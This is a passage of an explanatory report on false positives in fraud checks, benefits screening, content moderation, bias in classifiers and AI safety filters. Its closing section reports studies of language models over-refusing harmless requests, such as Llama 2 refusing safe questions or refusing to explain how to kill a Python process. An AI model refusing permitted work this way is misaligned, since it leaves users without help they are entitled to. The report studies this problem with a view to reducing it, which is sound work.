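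A precision of 45% is high compared with most of the systems described so far. By the cost rule, acting on these claims was justified if paying a fraudulent one did more than 1.2 times as much harm as suspending a genuine one. But suspensions were especially harmful because the EDD stopped payments before questioning claimants, so people who had lost their jobs also lost the benefits that replaced their wages, often for weeks. Asking for proof while continuing to pay for a short time would have let some more fraud through but spared many of the 600,000.

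The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that the EDD's incentives had led it to put holding down employers' costs and preventing fraud ahead of paying eligible workers promptly. Employers pay for ordinary unemployment benefits through a tax, and the system pays nothing when a wrongly refused worker doesn't appeal. More than half of the EDD's refusals were overturned on appeal, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country.

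In the EDD's defence, it faced fraud that it later estimated at about $20 billion, mostly from the federal programmes. The department also said that its new checks had stopped attempted fraud worth $125 billion. That figure is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened to claims that the state never paid. But criminal groups were applying in several states at once, and a state that kept paying without checks could expect to attract more of them.

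### Social Security's telephone check

The US Social Security Administration had a similar incentive in 2025 but much less fraud to find. According to the agency, about 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved someone phoning to change bank details. Members of the Trump administration had misstated this as 40% of calls to the agency being fraudulent. In April, the agency began running fraud checks on benefit claims made by phone, after dropping a plan to make many phone applicants prove their identity online or in person.

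The news site Nextgov/FCW reported the results in May, citing an internal agency document. The check found that fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims were potentially fraudulent and that only two had a high probability of fraud. The agency held claims for three days to carry out the checks, and retirement claims took 25% longer to process.

If each of the 110,000 claims waited the full three days, applicants waited 165,000 days per highly suspicious claim. Even if one fraudulent claim cost the agency $100,000, the check would be worthwhile only if delaying a genuine claim by a day did less than about 61 cents' worth of harm. The agency does not bear that harm, because it owes applicants the same benefits whether it processes the claim this week or next, but a stolen benefit can become a news story.

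The check may also have deterred some criminals from phoning, in which case the two suspicious claims understate its value. The agency had no comparison group of unchecked calls, so the results cannot rule this out. Checking a random sample of claims first would have shown how much fraud there was before every phone applicant had to wait.

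## Content moderation made stricter and then looser

Banks publish little about how many legitimate payments they hold. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have published more about their mistakes, and each has deliberately made a large change in how strictly it enforces its rules. In spring 2020, YouTube let software remove many more videos without human review. In January 2025, Meta set its software to remove less. Other things changed at the same time in both cases, so neither isolates the effect of stricter or looser enforcement.

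### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to check them. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

When the pandemic began, YouTube sent many of its roughly 10,000 reviewers home and let software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some would be harmless. It could have flagged only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. YouTube said it made this choice because protecting its users came first. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and the software took down harmless dares and challenges along with the dangerous ones.

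The results for the first full quarter are below. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* provides most of the figures, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* provides the number of reinstatements for the first quarter.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
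| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

(A later Tubefilter story puts first-quarter removals at 6.1 million, but YouTube said that removals more than doubled, which fits the lower figure.)

Creators appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, as if three quarters of the extra appeals had succeeded. The extra removals were therefore probably much less accurate than the usual ones, as tends to happen when an operator lowers the threshold for removal.

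The total number of mistakes is much harder to estimate. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed, or 161,000. If the videos that nobody appealed had been removed by mistake as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 5.6 million mistakes. The true number is presumably between these two. People who know they broke the rules seldom appeal, but people who don't care about the video seldom do either. *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (Axios, 2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also put more staff on appeals that quarter, which may have changed how many succeeded.

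These counts also don't measure how much harm the policy prevented. Removals for extremism more than tripled, but the additional removals probably included news reports and documentaries about extremism as well as extremist videos, and the counts don't separate the two.

YouTube limited the damage to creators. It normally gives a channel a strike for breaking the rules, and repeated strikes can end the channel. During this period, it gave no strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. The number of channels removed stayed at about 2 million a quarter while the number of videos removed doubled. In effect, YouTube set a higher threshold for punishing a channel than for removing a video.

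The company partly reversed course in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that more reviewers were coming back, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. He wanted them especially for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation, where the decision often depends on context. Software still made most removals. Reviewers who understand the context have evidence the software lacks, so bringing them back could reduce both kinds of error.

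### Meta raises its thresholds

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would loosen its moderation, saying that the company had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. Meta's software would look only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would generally wait for users to report milder violations, such as most bullying. It would also require more confidence before removing anything.

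Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that 10–20% of those removals were mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta then switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

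The company reported the effect on mistakes in stages:

- **First quarter of 2025:** Mistakes in the US fell by half compared with the end of 2024.
- **Second quarter:** The reduction in the US reached more than 75%, measured weekly, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).
- **Third quarter:** Meta gave global figures for the first time, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.
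- **Fourth quarter:** The rate of mistakes stayed about the same, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).
- **Mid-2026:** Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

These figures depend on how Meta samples and labels its own decisions, and they switch from a percentage fall in the US to a global level, so they don't form a single series. Meta gave no count of false positives for late 2025, saying only that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items posted in a quarter. Since nearly all posts are legitimate, that percentage is close to a false positive rate. It is low, but it would still allow up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

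### What happened to harmful content

Meta measures missed abuse by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. A prevalence of 0.07% means 7 in 10,000 views are of such posts. Meta said prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, and gave a reason for each exception.

| Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
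| Q1 2025 | Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | People shared more of it in March |
| Q1 2025 | Violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Violent content on Facebook rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Adult content on Instagram appeared to rise | Better measurement, with no real increase in views |
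| Q3 2025 | Violent and adult content rose on both platforms, and bullying on Facebook | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q4 2025 | Adult content on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | New training and procedures for reviewers |
| H1 2026 | Adult content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Large language models closed gaps in enforcement |
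| H1 2026 | Violent content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram | Real-world events |

Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together they cover a threefold rise in the share of Facebook views that go to violent content, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in mid-2026. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its effort to reduce mistakes, and said in August 2025 that it had taken steps to limit the damage. It is impossible to say how much of the total rise comes from looser enforcement, because reviewers began labelling samples differently partway through, and wars and attacks also affect what people post.

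The rise in bullying was much smaller, at about one extra view in 10,000, while the number of mistakes halved. But bullying falls heavily on a few people, so an average over all views is a poor measure of it and hardly changes when one person gets 50 abusive comments in an evening.

Meta also changed its rules in January 2025, dropping some restrictions on what people may say about subjects such as immigration and gender. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count towards prevalence, even if they upset people as much as before.

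### Did Meta just look for less?

Critics soon objected that mistakes had fallen because Meta was enforcing its rules less. The digital rights group SMEX argued that a company that takes down fewer minor violations will inevitably make fewer mistakes, whether or not the platform is safer. Social Media Today made the same point about the second quarter, when action against bullying dropped sharply.

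Meta's numbers largely support them. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action against bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If 20% of the earlier hateful conduct removals were mistakes, the top of Meta's range, then eliminating every mistake would explain only about 1.5 million of the 4 million drop. The other 2.5 million would be correct removals that Meta no longer made. Some of those posts no longer broke the rules, and people may have posted less hateful content in 2025, but Meta probably left up many posts that broke its earlier rules.

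The precision figures also suggest that mistakes fell mostly because Meta removed less, and to a smaller extent because it removed content more accurately. If 10–20% of removals were mistakes before the change and 10% were mistakes after it, the number of mistakes could fall by 75% only if removals fell by half to three quarters. This calculation is rough because it applies Meta's global precision to the US, where the company may have been more accurate.

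The change could still have been the right decision under the cost rule, if Meta had been giving too little weight to its legitimate users. Meta acknowledged the trade-off in May 2025. The critics object to how the change was presented, because a company that reports the benefit in its headline and the drawback in a list of exceptions makes a trade-off look like an improvement.

### Newer AI and both kinds of error

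Meta now says it can reduce both kinds of error by replacing older classifiers and human reviewers with large language models. In an early test, the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). They also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older systems covered about 80 languages.

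The best evidence outside a test comes from Facebook in early 2026, when the prevalence of adult content fell by almost a third while overall precision held steady or rose slightly. But Meta doesn't report precision for adult content separately, so mistakes in that area may have risen while others fell.

Across all kinds of content, Meta makes the more modest claim that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers had a precision of 90%, the new systems would have a precision of about 92%, so about one removal in 12 would still be a mistake.

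By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of the work in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some of the remaining teams have half the staff they used to. Results could be getting worse for speakers of less common languages even if the average is improving, because those speakers make up a small part of any global sample.

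Two cases from October 2026 show that averages are a poor measure of the harm from a particular mistake. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Both are reasonable signs of a malicious bot, but a busy campaign can produce them too. A suspension like this would count as one error among millions in Meta's statistics.

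During Brazil's election, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its accounts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side, and his opponent's campaign later said that it had also been treated unfairly. Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the candidates' advertising accounts within two hours, a guarantee that ordinary users don't have.

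### Wrongly banned accounts

Neither company loosened its rules on child sexual abuse material. In 2020 YouTube accepted more mistakes with this material than with other content, and Meta kept searching for it after January 2025. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent about 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 2.6 million in the last quarter to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

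Because one missed image can do terrible harm to a child, Meta may permanently disable an account after a single violation of this kind. But a false positive also does far more harm here than it does for an ordinary post. The user can lose years of photos and contacts, and perhaps a business, while facing one of the worst possible accusations.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until the New York Times stepped in. If a hacker posts abusive material from a stolen account, banning the account's owner is wrong even though the classifier is right to flag the material.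 Meta's precision figures would count the removal as correct and would not show the ban.

The same article describes Camille Hanson, who lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal within a week and told her she couldn't request another review. A Meta spokesman said the company's older tools, not the new AI, had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, but this doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

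Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but many users dispute this. More than 60,000 have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals, and the company has laid off staff who used to do that work. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because an automated rejection and a hurried human one may look identical to the user.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, took its first case on a banned account in 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that the Board received more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Some said they had opened a new account just to pay for customer support, and that Meta then disabled it too, for evading the ban. The comments can't show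 how common wrongful bans are, since innocent people have more reason to write in and guilty ones may also deny what they did. But commenters repeatedly described getting no explanation, no working appeal and no sign that a human was involved.

The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In June, the Board upheld the ban. It also found that Meta had missed both threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. Meta had therefore failed to catch a serious offender while, by many accounts, it was banning innocent people.

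The Board criticized Instagram for having almost nothing between a mild penalty and a permanent ban. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live, which many users never do. The Board suggested stopping offenders from posting for a fixed time instead. This would also help people whom Meta has flagged by mistake. Meta could hide a suspected image and freeze the account at once, on fairly weak evidence, and delete the account only after a person had reviewed it. Children would have the same protection during the review, and an innocent owner would lose access for days instead of losing the account permanently.

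The Board also said that companies should tell banned users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them argue their case in writing, have people review borderline cases first, and publish figures on disabled accounts. Because the case was a pilot, these are principles rather than formal recommendations, and the Board still can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

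The Oversight Board announced another case that Meta had referred on December 2, 2026. A reviewer had disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name included a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. According to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta sometimes bans an account based on a single element, such as its name or picture. The Board will consider how much context a reviewer should need before doing so.

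## Counting false positives and finding who receives them

A shop can't re-examine a payment it declined the way Meta can re-examine a post it removed to see whether it broke the rules. Fraud usually comes to light when the cardholder disputes the payment, and nobody disputes a payment that never went through. A blocked payment therefore leaves much the same record whether it came from a thief or an honest customer. Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that a company that blocks a payment has only a suspicion and no confirmed label.

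The missing labels also make the next classifier worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe, Manapat describes training a fraud model at the end of one year and retraining it the same way a year later. The second model was much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the second could learn only from the payments the first had let through. Fraudsters had also adapted somewhat, but Manapat says that did not explain such a large drop.

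An operator could instead label every payment it blocked as fraud. Some of those payments came from honest customers, so the next model learns to treat people like them as fraudsters. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) warns that these false labels can undo attempts to make a fraud detector fairer, and advises dealing with them first.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud, because they never check the claims that their model rates as safe. It recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with suspicious claims more likely to be chosen.

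### Letting some flagged payments through

According to Manapat, Stripe addresses this by letting a small random share of flagged payments through and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. In his invented example, the system would normally block payments that score above 50 but lets 5% of them through, so each released payment represents 20 flagged ones.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50, released | Score above 50, estimated total |
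| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The estimated precision is 80%, and the estimated recall is 89% (80,000 out of 90,000). The false positive rate is 2.2% (20,000 out of 910,000). Without the released payments, the operator would know only the first column.

Stripe released a larger share of payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and releasing the same share at every score would waste money. Each released payment is weighted by 1 divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. Stripe can also use the same data to check how a different threshold or a new model would have performed, before trying it on customers.

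The estimates can still mislead. If Stripe releases a payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of release, it counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's early charts jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Even with equal weights, if a small business blocks 1,000 payments and releases 50, an estimated precision of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The method also assumes that payments are independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat handles this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session rather than each payment separately. The labels are imperfect too. Disputes can take weeks to arrive, so Stripe waited about 60 days before using new data. If the cardholder never notices a fraudulent payment, it will look like a false positive.

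This method costs money because the operator knowingly lets some fraud through. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for it. I think it is the best available measure where an operator can afford the losses, because it tests the decision against what happened next. But a platform could hardly release one in 20 suspected images of child abuse to check for complaints.

### Checking samples and counting appeals

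A platform can have people check removed content without putting it back online. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it acted on, in several languages, and has people label each item as breaking the rules or not. Two people may check the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta publishes the result as a range to allow for chance differences between samples.

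The range does not account for labelling errors. If true precision is 90% and labellers get 5% of items wrong in each direction, measured precision will be 86%, which makes Meta look worse than it is. But if labellers misread a dialect in the same way as the system that removed the post, they will record a wrongful removal as correct. They also apply Meta's own rules, so they count a removal as correct even if the rule behind it is too broad.

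Overall precision depends heavily on the mix of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 200 million spam items with 99% precision and 8 million violent ones with 70% precision (the precision figures are invented). Overall precision is 97.9%, but more than half of the 4.4 million mistakes come from the violence rule. When Meta counts mistakes, it avoids this problem by measuring precision separately for each kind of harm and adding up the results.

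An error rate also depends on its denominator. For late 2025, Meta reported its mistaken removals both as less than 0.1% of everything posted and as about one in ten removals. Neither figure gives the number of people affected, which can rise if Meta removes more content, even when precision stays the same.

Appeals are easier to count, but they miss most mistakes. Some people never learn that a filter hid their message. Others don't care enough to appeal, can't find the form or expect to lose. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals and 60% of those appeals succeed, the platform reinstates 60 posts, or 0.6% of removals, even though 20% of removals were mistakes.

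The success rate of appeals can be wrong in the other direction. If 1% of the users who broke the rules also appeal and all of them fail, there are 180 appeals and a third succeed. Similarly, half of appeals to YouTube succeeded in spring 2020, but YouTube restored only 1.4% of removed videos. A platform can also lower its count of successful appeals by making it harder to appeal, which is a good reason not to judge it on that number alone.

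### When deterrence looks like failure

Suppose a new defence catches 950 fraudsters a month and wrongly flags 50 honest customers. Its precision is 95%. Most of the fraudsters then give up because their method no longer works. The defence now catches 50 a month and still flags 50 honest customers, so its precision has fallen to 50%. Honest customers are no worse off, and there is far less fraud.

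A manager who looks only at precision might switch off the defence. Yeh, Lee and Pan, in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, describe this happening to a model that detects stolen identity documents. Fraudsters stopped within hours of its launch, its measured performance collapsed, and the company removed it. The fraudsters then came back. Yeh, Lee and Pan work for Persona, which sells identity checks, and they offer the story as an example, without data.

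The false positive rate doesn't have this problem. With a million honest customers, it is 0.005% both before and after the fraudsters leave. Yeh and colleagues therefore start by choosing what share of honest users they are willing to reject. Their reviewers check cases from the most suspicious down until the number of honest users they find reaches that limit, and the score at that point becomes the threshold. With a limit of 0.1% and a million users, they stop after finding 1,000 honest users, which usually means checking only a few thousand cases because fraud is rare.

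They then test the model on a collection of known attacks. At a limit of 0.1%, it must catch at least 60% of them before Persona will use it. This measure doesn't fall when attackers leave, but it gives little information about how well the model catches attacks that nobody has thought to collect.

Low precision doesn't prove deterrence, because the attackers may have moved on for another reason or there may never have been many. Letting a random share of flagged payments through won't settle the question, since thieves can't tell which payments will get through and will respond to the overall chance of success. A better test is to introduce the defence in some regions or businesses before others and compare how often people attack them.

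### Requests, sessions and people

A low error rate per request can still interrupt many people. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests and a session contains 40 requests, the chance of at least one block is

1 − 0.9995⁴⁰ ≈ 2%.

An AI agent that makes 1,000 requests in one job has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. Published block rates for AI models are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same unit, such as requests or jobs.

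These calculations assume that blocks are independent, but often they aren't. A programmer working on network security may trigger the filter ten times in an afternoon, while other users never trigger it. If every affected session has ten blocks, only 0.2% of sessions are affected. The rate per request is the same, but a tenth as many sessions are affected, and the harm to each is probably much worse.

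A bank that reports only its false positive rate per payment also cannot tell whether the errors are spread across many customers or concentrated on a few. If a million honest customers each make 100 payments a year and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the bank wrongly blocks 100,000 payments. If the errors are independent, about 95,000 customers have at least one payment blocked, and only about 150 have three or more. At the other extreme, the same 100,000 errors could fall on 1,000 customers who have every payment blocked all year.

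False positives for the same customer are probably not independent, because a customer whose address, device or spending looks suspicious today will usually look much the same tomorrow. Operators could count how many people they wrongly flag more than once, and record when someone has already passed a check. They would need to use those records with some care, since a thief who takes over a cleared account would inherit its good record.

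False positives also add up when an operator runs several classifiers. Ten models that each wrongly reject 0.1% of users could together wrongly reject up to 1%, if they reject different people. Persona has this problem whenever it adds a model to its system, and Yeh and colleagues say the company tolerates the higher rate for a while, then adjusts the whole system back to its target.

### Better decisions or a narrower rule

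An operator can report fewer false positives because it has become better at telling abusive and legitimate items apart, or because it has decided to flag less. Stripe reports the first kind of improvement against criminals who test stolen card numbers by making many small payments. It says it now misses half as many of these attacks as before, and wrongly flags no larger a share of legitimate payments.

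Meta's changes in early 2025 look more like the second. The company removed less hateful conduct and bullying, and halved its spam removals from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Changing the wording of a rule can have a similar effect. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group now uses for itself. One of the systems, Google's ShieldGemma, reads its policy as ordinary text. When the researchers added a sentence allowing reclaimed language, ShieldGemma's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. It made fewer mistakes overall, mostly because it had become more lenient, but it was no better at telling the two uses apart.

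Narrowing a rule may still be right, especially if the old one covered things the operator never meant to ban. To tell which change has happened, an outsider needs both error rates from before and after the change, measured on the same cases. A measure of how well the system ranks abusive items above legitimate ones also helps, because moving the threshold doesn't change it.

### Dialect and language

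Even a correct average error rate can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) provide the best-known evidence in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They took two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that paid workers had labelled for offensive language. A separate program estimated from the words whether each tweet was in African American English or in English more typical of white Americans. They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on the two groups of tweets.

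With the first collection, the classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy did not reflect this disparity, as it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). This was apparently because the workers had labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, and the classifier's labels matched theirs.

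The true gap may have been larger. The 46.3% covers only tweets that the workers labeled inoffensive, and they seem to have mislabeled many others as offensive. When Sap and colleagues told a new set of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, those workers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. If a classifier flags a harmless tweet that was labeled offensive, the flag counts as correct.

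That study tested research classifiers from 2019 and used a program to guess the dialect. In newer tests, the problem remains in some systems but varies a lot. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services relied too much on words such as "black", so they flagged harmless posts about minorities and replies that argued against hate, and missed hateful posts that avoided obvious words.

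Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had an AI model rewrite the same image requests in five dialects of English, then ran them through filters that guard image generators. Any difference in results should come from the dialect, because the requested picture is the same. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

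Adding random typos to the standard requests did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling wasn't the main reason. Retraining the filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the gap. The main weakness is that a machine wrote the dialect text, and real speakers might write differently.

In the same test, OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless requests in standard English, but it missed most toxic ones. It caught 30.0% of toxic requests in standard English and only 25.4% in Jamaican English, which a count of false positives alone would not show.

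A low false positive rate can also be misleading when comparing languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. One of the larger AI models wrongly flagged 26.2% of harmless posts in English and 19.9% in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it missed 8.6% of subtle hate in English and 77.1% in Hindi. It flagged less Hindi because it was worse at interpreting the language, so the lower false positive rate doesn't mean that Hindi speakers were treated better.

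Two of the three researchers work for a moderation company, and the AI models they tested were built to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. The researchers also warn against reading too much into differences between languages. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and testers try 100 posts per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance alone.

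Some failures are too large for that explanation to account for. Chance and Chang used an existing collection of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and already labelled by members of the affected communities. WildGuard, another model built to check conversations with AI, flagged every reclaimed use of the slurs.

Fraud teams may find such patterns harder to see. Tax and colleagues note that online shops often don't record customers' race or sex, so the shops can't compare error rates between those groups. Correcting for differences between groups can also create a loophole. If a detector is more lenient towards customers from a particular country, a thief can pretend to be there.

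### People who share a name with a suspect

Financial companies also check customers' names against government lists of terrorists, drug traffickers and others they are barred from doing business with. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed his name as a match for one on the US Treasury's list. His wife bought the car instead. TransUnion, which supplied the report, had compared only first and last names.

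The case reached the US Supreme Court as TransUnion v. Ramirez and covered 8,185 people with such an alert on their files. TransUnion had sent businesses the credit reports of 1,853 of them during the seven months at issue. In 2021 the court decided that only those 1,853 people had suffered the kind of harm that let them sue over the inaccurate alerts. The others' alerts might have caused trouble the next time they applied for credit.

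False name matches can recur for the same people and never affect those whose names resemble nothing on the list. Someone who shares a listed name can trigger an alert at every company that uses the same method. Comparing dates of birth as well would probably clear many of these alerts immediately. If the list contains many Spanish or Arabic names, people with common Spanish or Arabic names will also be wrongly flagged more often, even though the software doesn't use ethnicity as an input.

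### When adapting costs some groups more

Groups can also receive unequal errors because a classifier is harder for some groups to satisfy than for others. Milli and colleagues measured social burden, the effort that qualified people have to make. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) show that this unequal difficulty can also lead to wrong decisions that favour the already advantaged group.

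Suppose people with a true score of 60 or more deserve to be accepted. Everyone can pay to raise their apparent score, but members of group A can afford 10 extra points and members of group B only 4. To judge both groups correctly, the institution should set the threshold at 70 for group A and 64 for group B. If it has to use a single threshold, it may choose 67. Members of group A then get in with true scores as low as 57, while members of group B with true scores of at least 60 but below 63 are turned away.

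In this report's terms, the institution makes false negatives in group A and false positives in group B. Moving the threshold can only shift the errors from one group to the other. With a threshold of 70, the institution makes no mistakes in group A, but members of group B need a true score of 66 to be accepted. With a threshold of 64, it judges group B correctly but accepts members of group A with a true score of 54.

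Small email senders are in a position like group B's, because authentication takes them more effort per message than it takes a large company. Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group that needs more effort can leave both groups worse off, because the institution may respond by raising its threshold. Subsidies are safer if the institution also commits to keeping the threshold where it was.

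## Refusal training and safety classifiers

AI companies block harmful requests by training the model to refuse them and by running separate safety classifiers that screen requests and answers. Both methods turn away some legitimate users, but operators have much more control over a classifier's errors. A classifier produces a score, so its operator can move the threshold for blocking, measure the change in false positives and false negatives, and move it back. A trained refusal comes from the same parameters as the model's other answers and has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants fewer refusals usually has to train the model again.

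The system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before each conversation, is the closest thing to an adjustable setting for refusals. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt. Removing the prompt cut the share of safe questions that the model refused outright from 38% to 14%, but the effect was inconsistent. Without the prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft but refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

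### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Developers teach a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals and adjusting the model's parameters until the refusals become likely. Those adjustments also affect other requests that the model processes similarly. The model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, because the question resembles one about killing a person. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts too strongly to particular words. Graham's first spam rules had the same weakness and blocked real mail for containing "click".

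Developers can add harmless lookalikes with helpful answers to the training data, but some over-refusal (the refusal of requests that the model should have answered) remains. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. For a harmless request, they measure how strongly the model prefers refusing to helping:

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

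One small training step on harmful requests changes this preference by about

η × (d_refuse − d_help) · d_harmful

where η is the size of the step and each d is the direction in which one kind of example pushes the model's parameters. The first two directions come from pairing the harmless request with a refusal and with a helpful answer. The third comes from the harmful requests. If the push from harmful requests has more in common with "refuse this" than with "answer this", the model becomes more inclined to refuse the harmless request too.

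Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a small version of Llama 2. Harmful examples also pushed in very similar directions, so their effects added up, while harmless examples pushed in more scattered directions. At the model's 13th layer, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes still formed visibly different groups, but the groups overlapped more and more in later layers. Some over-refusal may therefore occur because the model fails to use information it already has.

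The proposed remedy, GOAL, removes the part of each harmless lookalike's influence that lies along the shared refusal directions. It also trains the model to separate harmful and harmless requests internally. Compared with the next best method, it improved over-refusal scores by up to 14% and safety scores by up to 1.2%. Both kinds of error can therefore fall a little, at least in the models tested.

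### Tests of over-refusal

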